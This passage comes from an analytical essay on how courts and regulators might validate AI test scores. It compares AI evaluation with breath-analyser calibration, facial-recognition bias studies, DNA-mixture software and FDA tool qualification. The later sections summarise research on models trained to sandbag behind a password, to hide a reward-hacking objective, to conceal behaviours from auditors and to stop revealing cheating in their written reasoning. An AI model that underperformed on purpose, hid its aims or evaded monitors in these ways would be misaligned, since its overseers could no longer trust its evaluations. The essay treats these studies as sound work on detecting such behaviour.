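Many of these details come from the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), in which twenty drivers challenged the Alcotest. After a retired judge appointed as special master heard four months of testimony, the court held that the machine was scientifically reliable, subject to conditions. It halved the state's tolerance to 0.005 percentage points on either side of the mean, with an equivalent limit of 5%. It also ordered calibration every six months instead of every year, and required prosecutors to hand over the calibration records and make the operator available to testify.

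The court had also let the defendants examine the machine's source code, and the review revealed an error. When a driver gave a third breath, a buffer overflow (a program writing more data than the reserved space can hold) could make the machine report the wrong final result. The printout still showed the individual measurements correctly, so the court ordered prosecutors to recalculate the result from those. The defendants also complained that the programmers had followed no recognised design standard. The court declined to impose one because an exhaustive review had found few actual errors.

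Both sides of the AI debate can cite this case. The court accepted the machine mainly because of its measurements, tolerances and upkeep, and treated most complaints about the code as stylistic or theoretical. But the overflow was in software the state was already using to prosecute people. Black-box testing could have found it, though only if someone had tested sequences of three breaths and compared the final result with the individual readings.

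The review's implications for neural networks are less clear. A programmer can read source code line by line, as experts have asked to do with DNA-matching software, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. The judges could also rely on settled chemistry and physics.

The court's treatment of software versions is easier to copy. Its finding applied to version 3.11 of the New Jersey software, and the court ordered the state to lock the software, print the version number on every report and give public notice of changes. A regulator could likewise limit its approval of the triage assistant to one named version.

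### When the calibration fails

Ten years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018) showed how much depended on the machines' upkeep. The calibration procedure required a check of the solutions' temperature with a thermometer traceable to NIST's standards. Prosecutors had charged a police coordinator with skipping this step and falsely certifying that he had followed the procedure. Police had taken breath samples from 20,667 people on machines he had calibrated.

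The state argued that the missing check hardly mattered because the machine had other safeguards, including two more temperature probes, and ten things would have to go wrong at once to compromise a result. No other state using the Alcotest required the thermometer. But a second special master found that three relatively minor errors could cause a miscalibration that nobody would notice. The manufacturer, Draeger, supplied and calibrated both probes, and nobody knew how uncertain their readings were. The New Jersey Supreme Court adopted his findings and ruled that results from machines calibrated without a traceable thermometer were inadmissible. It vacated Cassidy's conviction, although she had pleaded guilty and had since died, and allowed other affected defendants to seek relief.

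It was enough for the court that the state could not show how wrong a reading might be, and the court did not need to find that any particular reading was wrong. In the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State v. Holland* (2011), drivers had already argued over whether results could stand when technicians had used a different make of thermometer from the one mentioned in *Chun*.

Few AI tests would meet this standard. If a developer tests its own model with its own cases and its own automated grader, the grader may be accurate, but, much like with Draeger's probes, outsiders have no independent reading to compare it with. Anyone who wants courts to treat AI tests like breath analysers should therefore expect courts to exclude many scores.

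### Facial recognition after *Bridges*

British judges have considered what a public body must check before it uses an opaque AI system. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged the police's use of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on several grounds, including a breach of the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups. The force had breached this duty because it had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex.

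The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential for commercial reasons. The judges thought this understandable, but held that it did not relieve the police of their own duty. They did not find that the software was biased, and they did not require anyone to explain how it recognised a face.

The force had figures only for people the system had flagged, because it had deleted the data on everyone else almost immediately. Without knowing how many women or Black people had walked past the cameras, nobody could work out what proportion of them the system had wrongly matched.

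South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. Tony Mansfield's report, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023), describes tests with about 400 volunteers from different demographic groups. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the police choose the threshold above which it raises an alert. At a threshold of 0.6, the live system recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. With 10,000 faces on the watchlist, it wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000. The differences in false matches between ethnic groups and between the sexes were not statistically significant at that threshold. At lower thresholds, false matches became more common and affected Black people disproportionately.

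This is about as close as AI testing has come to calibrating an instrument. The laboratory knew who each volunteer was, reported missed matches and false matches separately, and tied its figures to particular thresholds, all without having to interpret the network. But false matches were so rare at a threshold of 0.6 that a real difference between groups would have been hard to detect. The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that the system treats them equally.

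A further NPL test, which the Home Office published in December 2025, was much less reassuring. It covered the software that police use to search the Police National Database for a face from, say, a security camera. At one of the lower thresholds, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

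The Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported that police leaders learned of the bias in 2024 and raised the threshold, then reversed the change after forces complained that they were losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Better measurement cannot settle a dispute like this, because even if the laboratory tells the police what errors to expect at each threshold, someone still has to decide how many Black women it is acceptable to wrongly suspect for an extra lead.

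### Turning a benchmark into an instrument

Facial recognition suits the instrument argument unusually well because there is a fact about whose face is in the picture, whereas many AI tests rely on human opinion for their answer keys. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) propose that researchers describe these tests as engineers describe instruments. Researchers would set out the measuring procedure and report how closely repeated measurements agree, how much the results change when someone repeats the whole exercise under new conditions, and the test's resolution. Resolution is the smallest difference a test can detect; a metre stick, for example, cannot show which of two sheets of paper is thicker.

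Welty and colleagues' worked example is WordSim-353, a popular benchmark of whether computers can judge how similar two words are. People rated 353 pairs of words from 0 to 10, and a system does well if it ranks the pairs in much the same order as the average ratings do. But the raters often disagreed. Some gave "precedent" and "antecedent" 9.5, while others gave them 0. Welty and colleagues estimated the resolution at 1.8 points from a second experiment. Nearly half of all the differences between word pairs were smaller than that, which made much of the order that systems had to reproduce close to arbitrary.

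They then re-examined four systems that earlier researchers had scored at between 0.739 and 0.841 on this benchmark. Because the scores varied so much between raters, they found no statistically significant difference between any two systems. That conclusion may be too pessimistic, because their calculation seems to treat each system's ratings as coming from a separate group of people, although the same thirteen sets of ratings served for all four. Comparing the systems rater by rater would probably detect smaller differences. The systems also kept the same order when the team collected new ratings twice more.

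As with ImageNet, the systems' absolute scores were much less stable than their ranking. The weakest system scored higher on the original ratings than the strongest system did on one of the new sets. A regulator with a pass mark between those two scores would have passed all four systems on the original ratings and failed all four on that new set.

Some of the ratings were out of date. The average similarity rating for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19, presumably because the news had changed. An answer key can deteriorate much as a breath analyser's fuel cell does, so someone has to keep checking it.

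*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) calls for a discipline of "model metrology" to do this work. Researchers in machine translation and other fields have already worked hard on rigorous measurement, but the paper describes the exchange of knowledge between these groups as scattershot. AI testing does not yet have much of the professional organisation that supports breath testing.

### Thermometers before a theory of temperature

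One objection to the analogy is that many AI tests have no reference standard like the New Jersey coordinator's solutions. Welty and colleagues accept this and suggest calibrating different instruments against one another. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists managed something similar with thermometers.

Early makers of thermometers faced a circular problem. To show that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed a thermometer they could already trust. They began with the sensation of hot and cold, which was good enough for building devices that showed which of two things was warmer. Then they looked for fixed points to mark on a scale. Even boiling water was unreliable, because its temperature varied with the vessel and the amount of dissolved air, but the steam above it was steadier.

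In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, while assuming as little as possible about the nature of heat. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred them. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a theoretical definition of temperature in the same decade, but physicists needed years to connect it with real instruments.

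This history is good evidence that measurement does not have to wait for a theory. It also weakens one of Perrier's contrasts between AI and physical quantities. He notes that traditional measurement often relies on well-established rules, such as the rule that lengths add up, whereas it is unclear how to combine or even rank many properties of AI systems. But people learned to measure temperature even though temperatures do not add up in this way, as two cups of tea at 40 degrees do not make a pot at 80 degrees.

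A regulator could borrow Regnault's method by asking several independent teams to build tests of the same construct, with different cases and graders, and then running all the tests on the same systems. If the tests disagreed, at least some would be unfit for legal use, and the regulator would have learned this without interpreting any of the models.

Agreement between instruments would prove less than disagreement, however. Regnault could eliminate bad thermometers by comparing them, but consistency alone could not show that the remaining ones measured temperature correctly. Wu and Zhang could have trained ten networks that agreed perfectly about who looked like a criminal, and that would not have shown that any of them was right. Early thermometer makers could check their devices against sensations that nearly everyone shared, but people agree much less about what counts as "unsafe advice".

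A language model is also harder to measure reliably than water, because developers have reasons to train models to do well on famous benchmarks, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Tests of a model may therefore agree with one another and all be misleading about how it behaves elsewhere.

The comparison with thermometers works best for narrow properties that people can check in several independent ways, such as how often a face-recognition program makes a wrong match. For broad properties such as "safety", it is a reason to start building and comparing tests. A regulator that makes a licence depend on a single test of a broad property today is using something like a thermometer from 1700, when makers had not yet agreed on a scale.

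## The case for requiring knowledge of the internals

The engineers who design breath analysers know which substances might cause false readings. Acetone, which some people with diabetes breathe out, absorbs infrared light at some of the same wavelengths as alcohol. An engineer can work this out from chemistry before the device is used, and can add a fuel cell, which hardly reacts to acetone, as a check. Nobody can draw up a similar list of what might cause misleading test scores for a large neural network.

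People who want regulators and courts to require knowledge of a model's internals think calibration cannot make up for the lack of that knowledge. They also argue that a test reveals little about conditions it did not include, and that people have a right to reasons when a machine judges them. Some lawyers ask only that anyone who offers an AI system's output in court be required to bring an expert.

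### Knowing where an instrument fails

In *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the philosopher Eamon Duede asks what entitles scientists to rely on deep learning, which uses large neural networks. Scientists rely on an instrument largely because they understand the principles behind it, which lets them recognise when to distrust a reading. Duede argues that neither this justification nor the usual reasons for trusting a human expert apply to deep learning. He concludes that scientists need a different justification, not that they are wrong to rely on it, so his view is milder than a call to ban uninterpreted models.

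Regnault's work on thermometers is a weaker counterexample to the argument than it seems, because although he had no settled theory of heat, he knew how his thermometers were made and so which parts to vary. Someone testing the triage assistant has much less idea whether to vary the patient's age, the spelling or the order of the symptoms.

### What a finite test leaves out

The legal scholars Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito describe two image classifiers in *Machines Like Me* (2024), an article that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules excerpted in its papers for May 2026. One identified photographs of horses by a copyright tag that appeared only on those photographs. The other told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Either system could score well on photographs from the same collection and then fail on photographs where the tag or the snow no longer matched the animal.

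Such faults are easy to test for once someone suspects them. A tester could paste the tag onto a picture of a car and see whether the system labelled it a horse. Suspecting the tag is harder, and researchers discovered its role by examining how the system reached its answers.

Tests can also miss failures that occur only in rare conditions. Suppose the triage assistant gives dangerous advice whenever a patient mentions one particular drug, and one patient in 10,000 does so. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen cases include no such patient is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. If a million people use the assistant, about 100 will get the dangerous advice. The invented statute would allow this, because 0.01% is far below its limit of 1%. A law meant to prevent rare disasters could not allow it, and its regulator would need either far more test cases or some other way to find out about the drug.

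Adding more cases to a test does not help if none of them includes the condition that changes the model's behaviour. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built models that sandbag, meaning that they conceal an ability during a test. Some of these models performed worse unless the prompt contained a password, which an evaluator would be very unlikely to guess. With the password, each of them had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task. The builders also trained them to imitate a weaker model's answers, and evaluators reading transcripts could not reliably tell them from the weaker model. A developer could, in principle, use the same method to avoid designation under the AI Act.

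Defenders of testing have a well-known reply from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather board an experimental aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 safe flights and been carefully maintained but comes with no explanation. Most people would choose the second. But 100 safe flights cannot rule out a crash rate of nearly 3% at 95% confidence, and no airline could operate at that rate. Passengers trust real aircraft because engineers know roughly which stresses break a wing and can test for them. The example is good evidence that an untested explanation is worth little, but it does not show that testing alone is enough.

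### Reasons for the person judged

A patient or borrower may accept that a system is right 99% of the time and still want to know why it decided against them. Average accuracy does not explain an individual decision, and without reasons people cannot tell whether the system used wrong information about them or information it should not have used.

European law recognises this interest but requires less than an account of the internals. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The court added that an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result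 might be sufficient.

A company can often produce that last kind of explanation by black-box testing. It runs the system again with a higher income or a different address and reports what changes. This gives the customer something to correct or contest, but does not show whether the system's rule is sensible. The duty to give reasons therefore supports a right to some explanation, but does not require anyone to interpret the weights.

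The argument is also weaker in the voice-comparison case, because an American jury does not give reasons for its verdict, whether or not the evidence comes from a machine. The defendant can instead demand a fair chance to challenge the evidence, and many lawyers think this requires someone the defence can question.

### An expert in every case

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the New York City Bar Association and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, wanted courts to admit AI output only with an expert's support. Their comments on the 2025 text of Rule 707 appear in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' May papers. The ACLU argued that documents are a poor substitute for an expert, because a lawyer cannot cross-examine them and they often come from the company selling the tool. Even an accurate tool may fail in a particular case because someone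 forgot to calibrate it or update its software. The Innocence Project wanted a witness who could discuss the system's development, design, error rate and validation for the use in question.

Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, had some sympathy with this. He drafted one version of the rule that always required an expert to lay the foundation, and another that also required an expert to be available for cross-examination at trial. But he worried about the cost, and thought an absolute requirement would become outdated as people found other ways to validate AI. He also noted that the rule could hardly prescribe what an expert had to say at trial, so a witness might only report having pushed a button. He concluded that requiring an expert at trial would really be about providing a chance to cross-examine, whatever the quality of the testimony.

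Requiring an expert is therefore different from requiring knowledge of the internals. A speech scientist who had read every validation study could qualify as the expert without being able to say why the program matched two particular voices. Jurs and DeVito would also require the expert to trace how the system reached its specific conclusion, and would exclude the evidence if nobody could. They accept that this rule would exclude neural networks.

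Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney take the opposite view in *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence* (2025), which the committee also excerpted. They agree that no expert can explain exactly how such a model produced a finding, but they would admit the finding if independent tests had shown the technique to be valid and repeatable. They say that tests good enough for *Daubert* do not yet seem to exist for generative AI. Under either article's standard, courts would probably exclude most of these tools for now.

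The committee's papers also describe two cases in which courts rejected experts who had relied on software they could not explain. In *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025), a federal judge in Delaware rejected a damages expert's use of two commercial tools for valuing patents. The expert could not explain how the first tool calculated its scores. He understood the second, but the judge still rejected his use of it because he had not justified giving all its factors equal weight.

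In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, and could not remember what he had asked it. The New York court gave Copilot the same prompt several times and got a different figure each time. The judge could see from this crude black-box test that something was wrong, without a theory of the model. Capra reads the two cases as requiring an expert to be able to explain why an AI tool is reliable. A good validation study could be part of that explanation.

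### DNA-mixture software

Courts have already spent years on a similar dispute about DNA. A swab from a gun may hold DNA from three or four people, some of it degraded, and an analyst often cannot tell by eye whose it is. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix calculate a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

Here E is the DNA data, H₁ is the hypothesis that the suspect and, say, two unknown people contributed to the sample, and H₂ is the hypothesis that three unknown people did. A ratio of a million means the data are a million times more probable if the suspect contributed.

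In September 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed these programs in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. It regarded them as a major improvement on human judgement, but found that studies supported them only for mixtures of up to three people in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20% of the intact DNA and there was enough DNA for the method. The council also wanted more studies by people who had not developed the software. It objected that nobody had shown how accurate the programs were outside the tested range, although it did not doubt that the programmers understood their own programs. This is good evidence that knowing how a program works does not remove the need to validate it.

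The developers and their users responded with more tests. *Internal validation of STRmix* (Bright et al., 2018) pooled results from 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures of DNA from three to six contributors. Several of its authors had helped develop STRmix, so the study did not fully meet the demand for independence. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a STRmix result for a mixture in which the suspect's share of the DNA was only about 7%. The same year, a draft NIST review found too little public data for outsiders to assess how reliable DNA-mixture methods were.

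In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey murder case, the defendant also asked to see the source code of TrueAllele, a program the prosecutors relied on. Its maker, Cybergenetics, treated the code as a trade secret and pointed to the program's validation studies. The state's Appellate Division ordered access under a protective order so that the defence could prepare for the hearing on whether the method was scientifically acceptable. The judges reasoned that people who write software make mistakes, and that studies of the method could not settle whether this program carried it out properly.

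Problems with other programs supported the case for requiring knowledge of the internals. When a defence expert read the code of a DNA program developed for New York City's medical examiner, he found that it discarded some data in a way its users might not have known about. In Queensland, a coding fault in STRmix affected results in about 60 cases. Validation studies had not prevented either problem.

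### Why reading the code is not enough for AI

*Pickett* is probably the best precedent for people who want courts to look inside AI systems, but it does not transfer easily to neural networks. DNA-mixture software implements published equations, so a reviewer can compare the code with the equations and point to the line where they differ. The code that runs a neural network mostly describes how to multiply and add the weights. It would look much the same whether the network had learned to recognise voices or background hiss.

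If a court made a similar order in the voice-comparison case, the defence would get the ordinary software around the network, the training scripts and perhaps the weights. The ordinary software is worth reading because it cuts up the recordings, sets the threshold for a match and prints the result, and faults in it can be as damaging as the overflow in New Jersey's breath analyser. But a reviewer would have nothing to compare the weights with, because no published equation gives their correct values.

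At the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' January 2026 hearing on the 2025 text, lawyers worried about how far disclosure orders might go. Mark Abramowitz asked whether a party using a product built on ChatGPT would bring OpenAI's source code and training materials into the case. William Carlucci thought a full training set was too large and confidential to disclose in practice. Robert Friedman expected courts to struggle to separate essential records from excessive demands. Disclosure on that scale would be easier to justify if it reliably enabled the other side to understand how the model worked, but at present it usually does not.

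### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues (2024) placed a "grey-box" level between black-box and white-box access, where an auditor sees some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Casper and colleagues also suggested that a developer could let auditors run white-box methods through a controlled connection without receiving a copy of the weights, which would partly address the objection about trade secrets.

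Their scheme predates the spread of models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. On the definitions used here, this text is an output, not part of the internals. It need not match the computation behind the answer, though it is tempting to use as evidence because it reads like an explanation. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), researchers at OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but often stopped writing about it. The researchers advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the written reasoning, because that could make it useless for monitoring.

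A regulator who accepts a model's written reasoning as evidence therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model. The reasoning also reveals nothing about sandbagging if the model can underperform without writing out a plan. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so there was no written plan to find.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Audits of deliberately flawed models offer the most direct evidence of what access to the internals adds. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the program that rated its answers during training, including by exploiting that program's supposed biases. One supposed bias was to rate recipes higher if they included chocolate, whether or not it belonged there. They also trained the model not to reveal this objective.

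Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had both the weights and the training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it.

The experiment does not clearly show that access to the internals made the difference, because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data. The data included documents describing the biases the model had learned to exploit, so a team might have succeeded by searching those documents and ignoring the weights. Only one team was in the black-box condition, and its failure may also have been partly due to skill or luck. The audit included no problem-free model for comparison, so it could not show how often the same methods would raise a false alarm.

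### Later audits

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

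With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that used the internals helped less. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the tougher training, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

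Tools that examine a model's internals did help in some cases. One group of models was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In one version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity down into features that people can often label. Features connected with AI governance had led the agent to ask about AI policy. Two of the black-box tools did better, finding the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

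Some of these methods are called "black-box" but need more access than many public chat services allow. They let the agent dictate the first words of the model's answer, or make the model write the user's next message. A regulator could therefore gain a good deal by asking for more flexible access to a model's inputs and outputs, which is a smaller demand than asking for the weights.

The sandbagging study better supports examining a model's internals. Taylor and colleagues gave evaluators five models, two of which were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours, the evaluators had classified only one model correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged the three that weren't sandbagging, having relied too much on transcripts and prompts. But their probes, simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tasks.

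The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Most of the behaviours in *AuditBench* show up in a model's answers if someone asks the right question. The sandbagging models had learned to answer as a weaker model would, so a questioner had little to notice. Access to the internals probably matters most when someone has trained a model so that its answers give no visible sign of the problem. This supports requiring access in fewer situations than the general argument does, but those situations are serious for regulators. Both studies used purpose-built models, nearly all made from a single open model, so their percentages may not apply to commercial systems.

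### Readings that need their own validation

Defenders of testing reply that examining the internals is another kind of measurement. A probe converts numbers from inside the model into a score, and researchers have to choose its threshold and measure its error rate on models whose behaviour they already know. The only way to learn whether a probe detects deception is to check it against behaviour, so a regulator who doubts the approved test cannot simply consult the internals instead.

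The audits support this reply. Taylor and colleagues let the team that built the models add harmless quirks, and one such quirk, a habit of using double negatives, was enough to trigger the probes falsely. The evaluators also found the probes hard to calibrate and validate, so they did not know how far to trust them. In Sheshadri and colleagues' study, one tool altered a model's activity to make it more honest. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. A court that relied on such a confession would be making the same mistake as one that relied on an uncalibrated breath test.

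Internal evidence can still be useful despite this reply, as a second instrument can help even if it is imperfect. The New Jersey court wanted a traceable thermometer because the manufacturer's two probes might both be wrong. A reading from inside the model is useful in the same way if it tends to be wrong on different occasions from the behavioural test.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity as well as read it. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), a report published with the model, Anthropic described suppressing internal patterns that seemed to represent the model's awareness of being tested. In some cases the model then behaved worse. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened and saw the behaviour change. But they still relied on the model's behaviour to interpret the patterns, and Anthropic was examining its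 own model.

### What a regulator or court could still ask for

This reply defeats a general rule that nobody may rely on a score until someone has explained the model. Such a rule would exclude every large neural network, however well tested, because no validated method of explaining them exists. Several more limited demands remain defensible.

One use of a model's internals is to decide what to test next. The governance features in *AuditBench* proved nothing by themselves, but they led to a question, and the model's answers provided the evidence. This partly addresses the problem of the copyright tag. It also suggests that regulators should seek deeper access while they can still change the test. Annex VII of the AI Act makes such access a last resort, which may be too late if a model passes every test because nobody thought of the one it would fail.

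Another is permission to train a copy of the model. When Taylor and colleagues let the evaluators do this, training on a single correct worked example brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so the evaluators still classified only two of the five correctly. But a regulator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can use the higher score whether or not the model was sandbagging. The researchers warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

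Internal evidence could also count against a test score more readily than in its favour. A regulator has good reason to withhold a licence while it investigates a model that a probe has flagged. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence of safety until someone has measured how many bad models the probe misses.

In the voice-comparison case, errors are more likely to come from a noisy telephone line or an accent that was rare in the training data than from the program hiding its abilities, which nobody suspects. A defence expert would probably learn more about such errors by testing the program on a few hundred suitable recordings than by studying its weights for months.

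## The middle position: a score accepted for one stated use

A defence expert who tries the voice-comparison program on a few hundred noisy telephone recordings wants to know how far to trust it on recordings like the threatening call. People who hold the middle position think regulators and courts should ask the same kind of question about every test. They hold that no test is valid in general, and that a score supports a particular conclusion, for a stated use, only if someone has set out the argument from the score to the conclusion and found evidence for each step. That evidence may include facts about the model's internals, but it doesn't have to.

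The idea comes from educational testing. An examiner cannot look inside a pupil's brain to see whether she understands algebra, so psychologists had to work out what else could justify a conclusion drawn from her mark.

### Kane's four steps

The psychometrician Michael Kane gave this view its best-known form in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). Someone who wants to use a score first writes down the conclusion they intend to draw and every assumption it needs, then checks whether those assumptions are true. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare Kane's steps to the spans of a bridge, because one bad span can make the whole bridge useless. They advise researchers to spend their effort on the weakest step.

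In the invented triage example, the first step is scoring, which turns the transcripts into the figure of 4 unsafe answers in 1,000. This step is sound if the graders applied a sensible rule consistently. But a consistently applied rule can still be odd. The ImageNet contest let a program make five guesses about each picture and counted it right if any guess matched the label, so a program that answered "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer got full marks.

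The regulator first generalises from these 1,000 cases to all the cases the same doctors might have written in the same way. It then extrapolates to real patients, who may describe their symptoms badly or leave out the important one. More cases from the same doctors would strengthen the generalisation but do almost nothing for the extrapolation, which would need something like a supervised trial in a few clinics.

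The last step is the decision to let the company sell the assistant. Freiesleben and Zezulka take three conditions for this decision from Kane: the decision rule must reflect the costs and benefits of acting on the score, treat subgroups fairly and avoid bad effects on the wider system. Suppose the graders count an answer as unsafe only when it tells a sick person to stay at home. An assistant that sends everybody to hospital would get a perfect score, and emergency departments would fill with healthy people. The score would accurately measure one kind of mistake but would be a poor basis for a licence.

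### When a score generalises

Generalisation is the step that statisticians understand best. It treats the score R̂(f), here 0.004, as an estimate of the expected error R(f), which for the triage assistant is the true rate of unsafe advice on cases from the same source as the test. Write D for the set of n test cases (xᵢ, yᵢ), and P for the unknown distribution they come from. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify treating the estimate as a guide to the true rate:

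1. The test data are independent of the model, or f ⟂ D. A developer obviously breaks this condition by training on the test cases. It also breaks it by submitting twenty versions of the assistant to the same test and selling the one that did best.
2. The cases are independent draws from one distribution, or (xᵢ, yᵢ) ~ P for every i. If a doctor writes one case about chest pain and makes fifty more by changing the patient's age, the test contains far fewer than fifty-one independent cases.
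3. There are enough cases, so that |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ ε with high probability, where ε is the largest error the decision can tolerate. The gap tends to shrink as n grows, but a pass mark close to the score requires a much larger n.

These conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones are sometimes enough. For example, limited reuse of a test doesn't necessarily ruin it, though it may make the margin of error much wider. The cases can also be a random sample from a real population, such as last year's calls to a telephone health service.

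Nobody can test the second condition directly, which makes it awkward for a regulator. The evidence for it is mostly a record of how the cases were collected, so a regulator has good reason to require that record along with the score.

Separating the conditions also helps to identify why a score fails to hold up. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested models on a newly collected set of pictures and found that their accuracy dropped. The first suspected cause was that years of reuse had inflated the old scores. But the drop was smaller for newer, more accurate models, and reuse should, if anything, have made it larger for them. The paper instead attributes the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of pictures were collected. A regulator who made the same finding would need to sample cases more carefully, and keeping the old cases secret would not have helped.

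### Shrinking the conclusion to fit

If the evidence for a step is weak, the user can often draw a narrower conclusion from the score instead of discarding it. Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate this with the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which 160 teams tried to predict how American 15-year-olds and their households were doing. The data came from interviews with more than 4,200 families over fifteen years. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether someone had been laid off.

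The result does not establish that nobody can predict how people's lives will turn out. The generalisation step was sound, since the teams could not see the final answers, but the survey had 12,942 variables for only 4,242 families, which may have been too little data to learn from. The families were also poorer than average, and 15 is a volatile age. Another study reached 0.53 on the same scale when predicting the hourly wages of people in their forties. Researchers who later interviewed 40 of the families found a child whose good grades probably owed something to a network of supporters outside the immediate family, which the survey had not recorded.

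Freiesleben and Zezulka make the narrower claim that, with the data usually available, predictions about individual lives are likely to be poor, especially for young people from marginalised groups. That claim is still useful to a welfare agency considering buying software to make such predictions.

If the evidence covered only adults who wrote in English about new symptoms, the triage regulator could similarly license the assistant for them and require it to refer everyone else to a nurse.

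### How drug regulators qualify a tool

Drug regulators already accept tools on these terms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for a "context of use", a statement of what a tool measures, in which patients and for what purpose. The developer submits a letter of intent, then a plan, then the full evidence. If the FDA qualifies the tool, any drug company may use it in that context, and the FDA's reviewers no longer ask each company to prove that the tool is suitable. They still check whether the company stayed within the context and whether the drug works.

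The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI in drug applications asks companies to define the question and the context of use before they plan any tests, and to provide more evidence when the model has more influence on the decision or a wrong decision would do more harm. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, count this guidance among several regimes that require evaluation without saying how to do it. They think regulators left out detailed rules deliberately because such rules would soon be out of date. Without them, the applicant has to make the argument for a score.

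The clearest AI example is AIM-NASH, a program for grading liver biopsies in trials of drugs against MASH (formerly NASH), a disease in which fat in the liver leads to inflammation and scarring. To judge whether a drug has worked, pathologists grade the fat, inflammation, swollen cells and scarring in a biopsy. They often disagree, so trials have commonly relied on a consensus of three. The program's maker, the American company PathAI, trained it on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, who had examined over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials.

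In March 2025, the European Medicines Agency accepted AIM-NASH for use in these trials, on condition that a pathologist checks its readings. This was the agency's first qualification opinion on an AI tool. The opinion applies to a locked version of the model, and a major change would require a new qualification. The FDA qualified AIM-NASH in December 2025, its first AI tool for drug development. The FDA also requires a pathologist to review the tissue and the program's grades, and to take responsibility for the final reading.

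The main published validation, by Pulaski and colleagues in Nature Medicine (2024), compared expert pathologists working with and without the program, using the consensus of other experts as the reference. Pathologists using the program were more accurate on inflammation and swollen cells, and on whether the disease had resolved. On fat and scarring they were "non-inferior", meaning any loss of accuracy was within a margin set in advance. The program was also more consistent than people when it graded the same tissue again.

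Two cautious regulators accepted a neural network mainly because it agreed with experts, which is good evidence for the middle position. But the case was fairly easy. Medicine already had a grading scale for these biopsies, and regulators already accepted the grades as evidence about a drug, so PathAI only had to show that its program could help someone apply the scale. PathAI staff also co-wrote the study, so it was not fully independent. And a pathologist sees every slide, whereas no doctor would read the triage assistant's advice before the patient acted on it.

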